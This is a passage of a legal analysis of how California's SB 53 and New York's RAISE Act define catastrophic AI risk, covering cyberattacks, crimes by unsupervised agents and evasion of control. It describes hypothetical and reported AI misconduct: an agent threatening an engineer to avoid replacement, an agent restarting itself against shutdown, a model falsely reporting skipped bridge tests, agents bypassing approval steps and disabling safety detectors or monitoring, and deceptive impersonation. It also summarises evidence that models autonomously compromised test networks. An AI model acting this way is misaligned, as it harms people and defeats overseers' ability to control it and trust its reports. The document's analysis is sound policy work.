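| California Penal Code, section 502 | Knowingly accessing a computer without permission is an offence, with only a fine of up to $1,000 for a first violation that causes no injury | Separate offences cover deleting data, spreading malicious code and disrupting a service |
| New York Penal Law, article 156 | Knowingly using or accessing a computer without authorisation is a misdemeanour | Computer tampering covers altering or destroying someone else's data or programs |
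| Federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation is generally a crime if the intruder obtains information, and for some government computers access is enough | Intentional damage is a crime, and damage includes making data or a system unavailable |

An intruder can therefore commit a crime under any of these laws without damaging anything. The definition of a cyberattack in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary also includes the theft of controlled information. But "attack" suggests something more hostile than looking around, and the statute lists it alongside murder and extortion. Intrusion should still be enough, because the scale condition already requires enormous harm and there is little reason for the word "cyberattack" to require damage as well.

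Whether a cyberattack requires damage or only intrusion usually makes no difference, but it could matter if different actors caused the intrusion and the damage. Suppose a model breaks into a dam's control system without human oversight and leaves a way in, which a human crew uses the next day to flood the valley. If intrusion alone is a cyberattack, the model has committed a listed act, and the prong could apply if a court treated the events of both days as a single incident. If a cyberattack requires damage, only the human crew committed one.

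A flood of traffic can knock a payments company offline without anyone breaking into its systems. California and federal law both have offences that fit this. Most people would also call it a cyberattack, so the word can't be limited to break-ins.

*Permission.* A bank may hire a firm to test its security by having a model attack the bank's systems. The offences in the table all require acting without permission, so this test shouldn't count as a cyberattack even if it goes badly wrong. Once the model moves to a system the bank doesn't own, the bank's permission no longer covers the model's actions.

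An agent may also do damage with access that someone gave it. For example, a company's maintenance agent might use a valid administrator's password to delete all the company's records. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. But intentional damage is a separate federal offence. A California appeals court also held in *People v. Childs* (2013) that the state's law on disrupting computer services applied to a San Francisco network engineer who had used his authorised access to lock the city out of its own network. The maintenance agent's deletions could therefore be a cyberattack even though its password was valid.

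The computer crimes in the table require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and it is uncertain whether a model can do either. The prong partly avoids this difficulty because its phrase "committed by a human" applies only to murder, assault, extortion and theft, so nobody has to prove that a cyberattack would have been a crime if a human had done it. A court would probably look at what the model did. Finding a weakness, using it and working around the defences looks like an attack, but a badly written shopping agent crashing a website by refreshing a page too often probably doesn't.

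### The abilities that bring a model within the prong

The most obvious ability is finding and exploiting flaws in software, especially undiscovered ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, measured this on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

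A model that is good at finding flaws must still combine many steps into an attack and recover when one fails, without human help. In Irregular's separate test of complete attacks, which measures this ability, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The ability to operate unaided for long periods most clearly separates this prong from hacking skill alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

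Copies of a model could also coordinate an attack, with one searching for targets, others breaking in, and another deciding what to do next. The copy managing the others doesn't count as human supervision, so the whole group can act without meaningful human oversight. Many copies can also attack at the same time, which makes it easier to call the attack a single incident.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", comes close to the prong's wording. A model meets it if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, to meet this threshold.

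### The UK institute's network tests

AISI's tests are the best public evidence on complete attacks. The institute builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has a model work through them on its own.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model did not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A later version did, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version also did better on The Last Ones, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version.

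The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for a model to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Complete successes | Further detail |
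|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Average of 22 of the 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | |
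| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Might have succeeded with more time or different prompts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

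The models started without login details and were given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the network's research section (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

This is strong evidence that a model can satisfy the autonomy condition. A person chose the goal and started the run, but after that GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours with no human help, and GPT-6 Astra for almost two days. A criminal could leave a model alone with a target in the same way.

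The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI tightened further before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The range had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. A Windows protection against password theft was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in its next version.

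Other conditions made the work harder or could have limited the models' performance. The models had no internet access, and a small network with no real users offers fewer ways to break in than a large one. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them.

### From one network to a billion dollars

Causing $1 billion in damage is much harder than taking control of one small network. The tests didn't require the models to destroy anything, steal anything of value or stay hidden. They therefore don't show whether a model could do lasting harm to a large company's systems, or keep control of them while security staff tried to remove it.

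The cost of the attacks is unlikely to prevent a disaster, since 1,000 attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000. But 1,000 separate break-ins might legally count as 1,000 incidents, so a developer should think more about targets from which damage can spread.

In the NotPetya attack of 2017, attackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the code spread through companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Some of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the attack shows that a disaster on the scale required by these laws can begin in the network of one fairly small software company.

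Zero Energy simulated a small company's network. The result is more worrying than the size of the range suggests, because a small supplier can be a route into its customers' networks. A model would still have to find the right supplier, alter its product unnoticed, and build something that spread. A developer with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could not dismiss the risk as unforeseeable. Whether the risk is material depends largely on evidence the ranges don't provide, such as how well the safeguards work and how quickly real defenders respond.

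### Cyberattacks that people direct

If a gang uses a model to hack into a bank and a gang member approves each step, the attack appears to fall outside the autonomous-conduct prong. No other part of the definition covers it, even if it destroys $3 billion of the bank's property. The weapons prong doesn't extend to hacking, and the model never evaded anyone's control. Classifying the attack as extortion or theft wouldn't change the result, because the prong covers those crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

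The developer would therefore probably not have to file an incident report, because the harm did not result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If the gang member had fallen asleep and left the model to finish alone, the developer might have had to report the same loss.

This is hard to reconcile with SB 53's findings, which mention "malicious uses" of advanced models as well as malfunctions. It also differs from CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, which described the bill as requiring tests of whether models could "enable" cybercrime. That would include helping a human hacker.

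Much of the present danger also comes from human attackers. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals were using agent software designed for security testing, often with cheap open models. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their basic goals. The UK's AISI did not measure help to a human attacker, so its results on Zero Energy don't establish how much a frontier model would add for such a group.

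Reasonable arguments support the limit. A person who directs an attack can be prosecuted under existing laws. Skilled attackers also have many other tools, so a model may add less danger than it does for a novice with a pathogen. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new. Autonomy, by contrast, removes a constraint, since an attacker no longer needs a skilled person for every target.

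Defenders also need the same help as attackers. For example, a bank's engineers ask models to find flaws in the bank's software. A law that covered any assistance with a cyberattack might make AI developers wary of supporting ordinary security work. Even helping to fix a bug could count as assistance if the program later turned out to be malicious.

The dual-use argument is a better reason to set a high threshold for assistance than to leave assistance out. Biology is also dual-use, and the weapons prong addresses this by requiring "expert-level" help and a material contribution to a mass-casualty event. Legislators could have written "expert-level assistance in a cyberattack" and kept the $1 billion threshold, which would have excluded nearly all everyday security work. The point about existing tools is also weaker for frontier models than for the cheap open models that criminals were using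 in November, because both Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy.

The gap is narrower for a developer's tests than it first appears, because a model that can guide a gang through an attack on a well-defended bank can increasingly carry out the attack by itself. The developer has to assess that ability whether or not most criminals would choose to supervise the model. The omission matters more for a model that gives excellent advice but goes wrong after working alone for an hour. More of the strongest models fit that description in 2025 than at the end of 2026.

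The human oversight condition still affects which safeguards a developer needs. A company could reduce its catastrophic risk in the legal sense by making the model stop every hour until a person had reviewed its work and approved the next step. This would help against an agent acting in ways nobody intended, and it would inconvenience a criminal who wanted to leave the model unattended for a week. But it wouldn't hinder a gang that had someone at the keyboard to approve each step.

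## Murder, assault, extortion and theft by a machine

Besides cyberattacks, the autonomous-conduct prong covers unsupervised conduct that would be "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had done it. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), theft includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property through a lie.

The law has to treat the conduct as if a human had committed it because a model can't commit a crime. Criminal law imposes duties on persons, and *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares saying that AIs should follow the law, as it now stands, to saying that cows should. Without this hypothetical human, a developer could argue that no model can commit murder, and this half of the prong would never apply.

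But these crimes also depend on the person's state of mind. A driver who kills a pedestrian may have committed murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on what the driver knew and wanted. Neither law specifies what the imaginary human knows or wants.

Gervais and Nay (2026) warn in *The Phantom Agent* against attributing criminal intent to an AI system, because punishment presupposes someone who can meaningfully be blamed. That concern has less force here because the model is not on trial. A finding that it "committed theft" in this sense only helps to determine what its developer had to assess and report.

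### Three ways to supply a state of mind

A court could ignore the state of mind and look only at conduct. In *Law-Following AI*, a law review article on designing AI agents to obey the law, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider this approach for the crime of deceptive business practice. An agent that made a false statement to obtain property would commit "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. They argue that, for public policy, whether agents make harmful false statements matters more than whether they are morally culpable.

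This is a good design rule for agents but a poor reading of the prong. On this reading, an unsupervised model that miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 patients would count as committing murder, and a sales agent that repeated an error from a product database would count as committing theft. The laws refer to "the crime of" murder, which does not include accidental killing.

A second approach is to infer the model's purpose from its behaviour, as juries already do with people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using evidence such as the model's instructions, its training, the information it received and its written reasoning. Gervais and Nay report experiments in which AI agents changed strategy after repeated failures to keep pursuing a goal, and in which negotiating agents used deception to get better terms. They treat these results as evidence of what people who deploy such agents should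 expect, and don't claim to have found machine intent. Still, a jury would readily infer a purpose if a person kept trying new ways into a vault and lied to the guards.

If a model writes in its reasoning that a transfer will empty a customer's account and then makes the transfer, this supports a finding that it "knew" the result. The absence of such a sentence proves much less, because a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer, as O'Keefe and colleagues caution.

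In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would go further and presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They argue that the law considers what people actually thought mainly to protect human liberty. For example, people might say less in public if any honest mistake could make them liable for defamation. A program has no liberty to protect, so they argue that a company shouldn't escape liability on the grounds that its program had no intentions.

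That is a good argument for making companies pay for the harm their products do, which is Ayres and Balkin's subject, but it fits the prong less well. The definition of catastrophic risk already requires the risk to be foreseeable, so if foreseeable deaths counted as intended ones, the word "murder" would exclude hardly any deaths. Legislators also left manslaughter off the list, which suggests they did not want to treat every blameworthy killing as murder.

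The third approach is to imagine a human who had the same information and aims as the model. This approach is closest to the statute's wording. If the model had a chemical plant's safety manual and was trying to increase production, the court imagines a person with the same manual and the same goal. The court asks whether that person would have committed one of the four crimes.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version of this test that asks whether a *reasonable* person with the agent's information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harm. The word "reasonable" changes the question from what the killer knew to what the killer should have known. That is usually a test for negligence, and negligence isn't enough for murder. The imaginary human should instead have the beliefs and aims that the evidence suggests the model was acting on. The third approach therefore needs the second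 to supply that evidence, and the two together are the best reading of the prong.

They don't settle every case. Suppose a model receives 3,000 pages of documents, and one sentence in them warns that a valve must stay open. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a possible rule under which an AI "knows" whatever information it was given while running. A human given an hour with the same documents would probably have missed the sentence, but one who could read as quickly as the model might not have. The prong doesn't specify how many of the model's abilities the imaginary human shares.

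All three approaches lead to the same answer when a model steals because a user told it to. They differ mainly on mistakes and side effects.

### The four crimes in two criminal codes

Neither law specifies a criminal code. Each state's courts would most likely use that state's code, since "the crime of murder" in a California statute ordinarily means murder under California law.

Another possibility is to follow *Taylor v. United States* (1990), which concerned a federal law that mentioned burglary without defining it. States defined burglary differently, so the US Supreme Court gave the word one general meaning nationwide. The same method would give California and New York identical lists of crimes. But Congress was writing for 50 states with different codes, whereas the California and New York legislatures each had their own state's code.

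| Crime | California Penal Code | New York Penal Law |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawful killing with malice, which can be an intention to kill or conscious disregard for life; also killings during certain felonies | Intentional killing; reckless killing with "depraved indifference to human life"; also killings during certain felonies |
| Assault | An unlawful attempt to injure someone, with the present ability to do it | Causing physical injury on purpose or recklessly, or negligently with a weapon or dangerous instrument |
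| Extortion | Obtaining property, something else of value or an official act through wrongful force or fear | A type of larceny: obtaining property by making someone afraid of certain consequences |
| Theft | One crime that includes larceny, embezzlement and false pretences | Called "larceny", which includes embezzlement, false pretences and extortion |

The differences in names are probably harmless. New York's Penal Law has no general crime called "theft" and no separate crime called "extortion", but a court would almost certainly treat both words as references to larceny rather than accept a literal argument that they cover nothing in New York.

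Assault differs much more. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 915. Simple Assault* (2025) doesn't require that anyone be hurt or even touched. The defendant must do something on purpose that by its nature would "directly and probably" result in force against someone, and must know facts that would make a reasonable person realise this. The knowledge requirement is fairly easy to apply to a model, because it depends largely on what information the model had.

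Assault requires an actual injury in New York but not in California. This difference matters mainly when the only loss is property, because any incident that meets the scale condition through deaths or serious injuries will involve injured people. If a model swings a crane at a group of workers, who jump clear, and the crane destroys $1.2 billion of factory equipment, the model's conduct could be assault in California but not in New York.

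New York's version is broader because it includes reckless injury. This difference matters more for catastrophic risk, as the 60 deaths in the last example below show.

### An agent that impersonates a banker

A user tells an agent to make as much money as possible and leaves it alone for the weekend. The agent clones the voice of a bank's treasurer and persuades staff to send $1.2 billion to accounts it controls.

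This is theft by false pretence in California and larceny by false pretence in New York. The agent's instructions, the false identity and the choice of accounts are strong evidence of its purpose. If the agent had used stolen passwords instead of deceiving anyone, both codes would still cover the taking, and the act would probably also be a cyberattack.

State of mind matters when an AI agent makes a mistake. Suppose a bank's accounting agent relies on corrupted records showing that $1.2 billion in another bank's account belongs to the agent's bank, and it uses its ordinary access to move the money. On the outward-conduct reading, this is theft. But a human who honestly believed the records would generally have a defence in both states, so on the third reading the prong doesn't apply. The other bank may still be able to sue to recover the money.

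### An agent that threatens to publish secrets

Suppose an AI agent working for a drug company has authorised access to its trade secrets. With no meaningful oversight, the agent threatens to publish them unless the company sends $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency, and the company pays.

Extortion law in both states covers threats to expose a secret. In California, fear of that exposure is enough for extortion. New York's list of threats includes exposing secrets and ends with a broad category for acts calculated to do material harm to another person's business, reputation or finances.

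If the company refuses and the agent publishes the secrets, destroying $1.1 billion of their value, the answer is less certain. Nobody has obtained any property, so in New York this looks like attempted larceny, and the prong doesn't mention attempts. California also normally requires the extortionist to obtain something, but section 523 of its Penal Code punishes a written threat made with intent to extort as if the money had been paid. California's attorney general therefore has a better argument than New York's that the agent's conduct was extortion. This difference wouldn't matter if the agent had hacked into the company to get the secrets, because that would be a cyberattack in either state.

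An agent could also threaten someone to get something other than property, for example by telling an engineer that it would reveal an affair unless the engineer cancelled plans to replace it. New York would treat this as coercion, a separate crime that isn't on the list. In California, a prosecutor could argue that the cancellation was "anything of value", though that would stretch the phrase. The evasion prong may fit such a threat better than extortion does.

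### An agent that disables a gas detector

A user tells an AI agent at a chemical plant to increase production. A gas detector keeps stopping the line, so the agent switches the detector off. Gas escapes and kills 60 workers, though the agent was not trying to hurt anyone.

In California, killing someone unintentionally can be murder. Counsel Stack's *California § 187* (2026) gives the basic definition of murder, an unlawful killing "with malice aforethought", and Justia's *CA Penal Code § 188* (2024) provides that malice can be implied. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instructions (2025), implied malice requires that the act involved a high degree of probability of death, and that the killer knew it was dangerous to human life and deliberately acted with conscious disregard for life.

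Whether switching off the alarm would amount to murder depends heavily on what the agent knew. If the detector's readings showed a lethal leak already under way, and the agent had noted in its reasoning that people were in the building, a human who knew the same things and switched it off could well be guilty of murder. If the agent's records showed 30 false alarms in a row and no sign of a leak, the same act would be careless at worst. If the agent knew that the detector protected people from a possible but unlikely leak, switching it off would be reckless but probably not murder, because death was never highly probable.

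New York's murder law, *Murder in the second degree* (New York State Senate, 2024), requires both depraved indifference to human life and recklessness that creates a grave risk of death. *People v. Russell* (1998), as excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, defines recklessness as being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarding it. Depraved indifference is an additional state of mind, roughly not caring whether anyone dies.

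In 2014 New York's highest court heard the case of a driver who killed a pedestrian during a police chase. New York Appellate Digest's *Grossly Negligent and Reckless Driving Did Not Support Conviction* (2014) reports that his conviction for this kind of murder failed because there was evidence that he had tried to avoid hurting people. An agent that lowered the gas pressure or warned the workers before switching off the detector could benefit from the same reasoning. An agent that gave no weight to the workers because its instructions mentioned only production would be in a worse position, since a system that pursues a single goal and ignores everything else behaves much as if it did not care who dies.

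Even if causing the deaths isn't murder, it may be assault in New York. Section 120.00 of the Penal Law covers recklessly causing physical injury, and people killed by gas have suffered physical injury. The agent that knew a leak was possible and ignored the risk would therefore meet the condition. California's assault law is harder to apply because turning off a detector doesn't "directly and probably" apply force to anyone, since the gas does the harm and only if there is a leak.

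The same 60 deaths could therefore satisfy the prong in New York but not in California, despite the identical wording. A New York court might resist this reading because it would cover most reckless killings even though the prong omits manslaughter, but the reading follows from the ordinary meaning of assault in New York's code. The best argument for covering the deaths in California is that SB 53's findings mention "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, which supports reading "murder" broadly when a model ignores an obvious danger.

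### Serious crimes missing from the list

Both codes contain many other serious crimes, and nearly all of them would have counted under New York's June 2025 text. Omitting a crime from the list matters less when the same harm also involves a listed crime or falls under another prong.

| Crime left out | When the prongs may still cover the harm | What they probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Conscious disregard for life may amount to murder, and in New York a reckless killing may be assault | Careless killings, and many reckless ones in California |
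| Arson | A death in the fire will usually make it murder | Fires that destroy only property |
| Kidnapping | A death during the kidnapping will usually make it murder, and injuries may make it assault | Some injuries that nobody inflicted, such as illness from a lack of medicine |
| Property destruction | A model that breaks into a computer system to do the damage has carried out a cyberattack | Damage with machinery that the model is allowed to operate |
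| Robbery | Robbery includes theft | Very little |

A death during arson or kidnapping can count as murder because both states treat a killing during certain felonies as murder, even if the killer never intended it. Suppose an unsupervised model sets a warehouse fire that causes $1.5 billion in damage. The fire is outside this prong if nobody is hurt, but if a night guard dies in it, the prong applies because the incident involves murder and more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require the murder itself to have more than 50 victims.

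Manslaughter is the most important omission. Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* reproduces New York's definition of second-degree manslaughter, which includes recklessly causing a death. Advanced agents seem at least as likely to kill people by ignoring a risk as by setting out to kill them, since few ordinary tasks require killing anyone, but many can be done faster with fewer precautions. Adding "manslaughter" would have covered much of this risk in both states and removed the need to argue about assault.

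Even if the list included manslaughter, the scale condition would exclude nearly all industrial accidents involving AI. This weakens the argument for leaving manslaughter out, which is that including it could turn many accidents that safety regulators already handle into questions about a developer's catastrophic risk. Accidents that kill more than 50 people are rare enough that a developer could reasonably consider whether its model might cause one.

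### The abilities these crimes require

Deception for gain is the ability most relevant to theft. Gervais and Nay's negotiating agents invented limits on what they could accept, which is a common bargaining tactic and very different from stealing $1 billion. A more relevant test would check whether a model can maintain a false identity, answer a suspicious employee's questions and get a payment approved.

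Extortion also requires the ability to find something a victim fears and make a credible threat. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a fictional case set in 2028. An agent sees that a 16-year-old has made a large profit on cryptocurrency. It works out his identity from an email address, collects the names of hundreds of people he knows and creates fake pornographic images of him. It then threatens to send the images to those people unless he hands over 90% of the cryptocurrency. He sends $90,000. The agent passes the money through a service that hides its origin, then forwards it to the criminals who gave it the task.

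This combines research, image generation, coercion and handling money, so testing any one of these alone would understate the danger. Yet even a serious crime like this can fall far short of a catastrophic risk. The agent would need 11,112 victims who each paid $90,000 to take more than $1 billion, and a court might treat each victim as a separate incident. Developers therefore have more reason to test whether a model could deceive or threaten an institution that controls large sums, such as a bank or a payments company.

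An agent that persuades a bank to make a huge transfer still needs accounts that can receive the money, and the bank may reverse the payment when it discovers the fraud. A realistic assessment would look at whether the model can open accounts, recruit people to help and convert the money into something harder to recover.

Murder and assault on a large scale usually require physical effects, but the model doesn't need a robot body to cause them. In another of O'Keefe and colleagues' fictional cases, military agents take control of a politician's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Access to a vehicle, a power station or a chemical plant may be enough, and customers often provide that access. The gas-detector agent needed no unusual knowledge or skill. It had permission to operate the equipment, and it ignored an alarm. A developer that tests its model only in a chat window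 could miss this danger completely.

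## Evading the control of the developer or user

The evasion prong reads, in full, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Both laws define "frontier developer", but neither defines "evading", "control" or "user". The prong doesn't require a crime or an absence of human oversight. It can apply even when staff are supervising an agent in some sense, such as watching on a screen as it reopens a valve every time they close it.

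The scale condition still applies, but the evasion has no minimum length or seriousness. A model that evades its developer's or user's control for four minutes would qualify if 60 people died as a result.

### What counts as control

Specialists don't agree on what control over an AI system means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, common definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much narrower definition, limited to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss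 of Control* (2026) uses a much broader one that ties control to setting and achieving goals, so people can lose some control even to ordinary AI.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. For example, an engineering firm tells a model to run 40 load tests on a bridge design, and the model runs 31 but reports that the design passed all 40. The firm builds the bridge, which collapses and kills 60 people. Under the broad definition, the firm lost some control when the model skipped tests it was told to run. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, the firm never lost control, because anyone in the office could have switched the model off. The EU's wording is less clear, since the firm could shut the model down but perhaps couldn't "reliably direct" it.

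The narrow definition fits the prong poorly because the prong refers to the developer or user rather than to "anyone" and doesn't require control to be hard to regain. The broad definition would count every botched task as a loss of control. The EU's three abilities are the best guide, but the word "evading" implies that the model must also get past some control. In the bridge case, the prong arguably applies if the firm relied on the test report to decide whether to accept the model's design, because the false report got the model's work past a check. If the firm's own engineers tested every design and missed the flaw, the model's report was bad work but did not evade the firm's control.

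### Whether a malfunction can count as evasion

A company could argue that a model evades control only if it is trying to. "Evading" suggests a purpose, as in tax evasion. Legislators also used "loss of control" elsewhere in both laws, so they presumably meant something different by "evading".

But people also use "evade" where there is no intention, as when biologists write that a virus evades antibodies. When legislators want to require intent, they usually do so expressly, as in the federal tax law that punishes anyone who "willfully" attempts to evade a tax. The autonomous-conduct prong addresses state of mind by treating the conduct as if a human had committed it, but the evasion prong has no similar provision. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 also name "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, in the same sentence as loss of control.

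The best reading is that the model's own behaviour must defeat the control, whether or not it has anything like an intention. Three versions of the same failure show how this would work:

- A shutdown switch jams, and a model goes on running a chemical plant exactly as before. The model has done nothing to get around the switch, so this isn't evasion.
- An agent writes itself a recovery program that restarts it after a crash. The program treats the operators' shutdown command as a crash, so the agent keeps coming back. This is evasion, even if it began as a programming mistake.
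- The plant's engineers wrote the recovery program themselves. The model again did nothing to defeat the control, so the prong probably doesn't apply.

This reading also avoids a dispute over the word "rogue". Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the word attributes human qualities to software and obscures more important issues. A court could examine what the model did to the control without deciding whether the model rebelled.

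### Three similar phrases

The two laws use three other phrases that sound much like evasion but have different legal effects.

| Phrase | Where it matters | Whose control or oversight | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading the control | Definition of catastrophic risk | The developer's or the user's | A risk of harm that meets the scale condition |
| Loss of control | Incident reports | Not specified | Death or bodily injury, even to one person |
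| Deceptive techniques | Incident reports | The developer's only | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Circumventing oversight mechanisms | Contents of the framework | Not specified, but only during internal use | None |

**Loss of control** is broader than evasion because the model doesn't have to cause it. The jammed switch at the chemical plant is a loss of control, and the developer would have to report it if the runaway process burned a worker.

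"Loss of control" must have a wider meaning in these laws than in some AI safety research, because the reporting rule applies when a single person is hurt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because that definition limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. A court that used it could make the reporting rule almost useless.

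**Deceptive techniques** count only if the model uses them against the frontier developer. Moody describes an incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They made some edits under a username that imitated an administrator's by using a near-identical Cyrillic letter. This deceived people who used the wiki, but it would meet this part of the reporting rule only if it also deceived OpenAI in order to subvert the company's controls or monitoring.

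The same limit affects tests by outsiders. According to Moody, agents in the UK institute's July incident created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute used the models but did not develop them, so deceiving its staff would not be enough. The evasion prong has no such limit, because it also covers the user's control.

The wording on deception also refers to a model that uses techniques "to subvert" controls, which suggests a purpose. The evasion prong has no similar words, another reason to think that evasion doesn't require a purpose.

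**Circumventing oversight mechanisms** is one of the subjects that a framework must cover. A mechanism is a single safeguard, such as an approval step or a program that scans the model's activity, and a model can get around one while people remain in control. For instance, a coding agent might find that approvals take an hour and use an engineer's pre-approved key instead. If the team can still see what the agent is doing and stop it, the agent has circumvented a mechanism without seriously evading control.

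Both laws recognize that a model circumventing oversight can lead to catastrophic risk. This supports reading "evading" to include quietly avoiding a monitor as well as openly refusing to stop, since a company can't stop behavior it doesn't know about.

An escape can also fall outside all the reporting rules. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, writes that US lawmakers have yet to solve the problem of serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. If a model leaves its test environment without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer probably has nothing to report under either law.

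### The meaning of "developer or user"

Goodwin and the legal publication Lawfare both shorten the prong to evading the developer's control. This leaves out important cases in which an AI system evades only the user's control. For example, if a hospital orders its agent to stop changing patients' prescriptions and the agent carries on, the agent has evaded the hospital's control, even if the developer could cut it off at any moment.

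Courts could interpret "developer or user" in at least three ways. Under the first, evading either one is enough. Under the second, the model must evade both, so that neither can control it. The third is the same as the first, except that a model does not evade its user merely by following its developer's rules. The table applies each interpretation to six cases.

| Case | Either is enough | Both are required | Either, but the developer's rules come first |
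|---|---|---|---|
| A model switches off its developer's monitoring because a user asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model refuses a user's order because of its developer's rules | Arguably | No | No |
| Stolen weights do what a thief wants | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A model with openly released weights obeys the person running it | No | No | No |
| A model gets around a shutdown order | Yes | Only if neither can stop it | Yes, unless the developer's rules required it to keep running |
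| A model breaks out of a test environment | Yes | Only if neither can stop it | Yes |

*Obeying a user against the developer.* If a gang member gets a model's help by pretending to be a security researcher, the gang member, rather than the model, has probably evaded the developer's control. But if the model disables the developer's monitoring on the gang's instructions, the model's own actions defeat the control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that a system could undermine human control because someone instructs it to.

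The evasion prong could partly close the gap for cyberattacks that people direct. If a gang uses a model to rob a bank in a cyberattack and a gang member approves every step, the robbery is outside the autonomous-conduct prong. But it could fall under the evasion prong if the model also had to disable its developer's monitoring to continue the attack.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that aligning a model with its developer's aims can reduce the user's control. But an open refusal isn't really evasion, since the user knows about it and can use something else. If any reduction in the user's control counted as evasion, refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent would count, and the safeguard for one prong would trigger another.

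A refusal that kills people is harder to classify. Suppose a user orders a model to open a relief valve, but the model refuses because the developer's rules forbid releasing toxic gas, and the tank explodes and kills 60 people. If the user could have opened the valve by hand, the model did not evade anyone's control. Locking the manual controls would have evaded the user's control, unless the developer's rules take priority over the user's orders. This case is the strongest objection to always giving the developer's rules priority.

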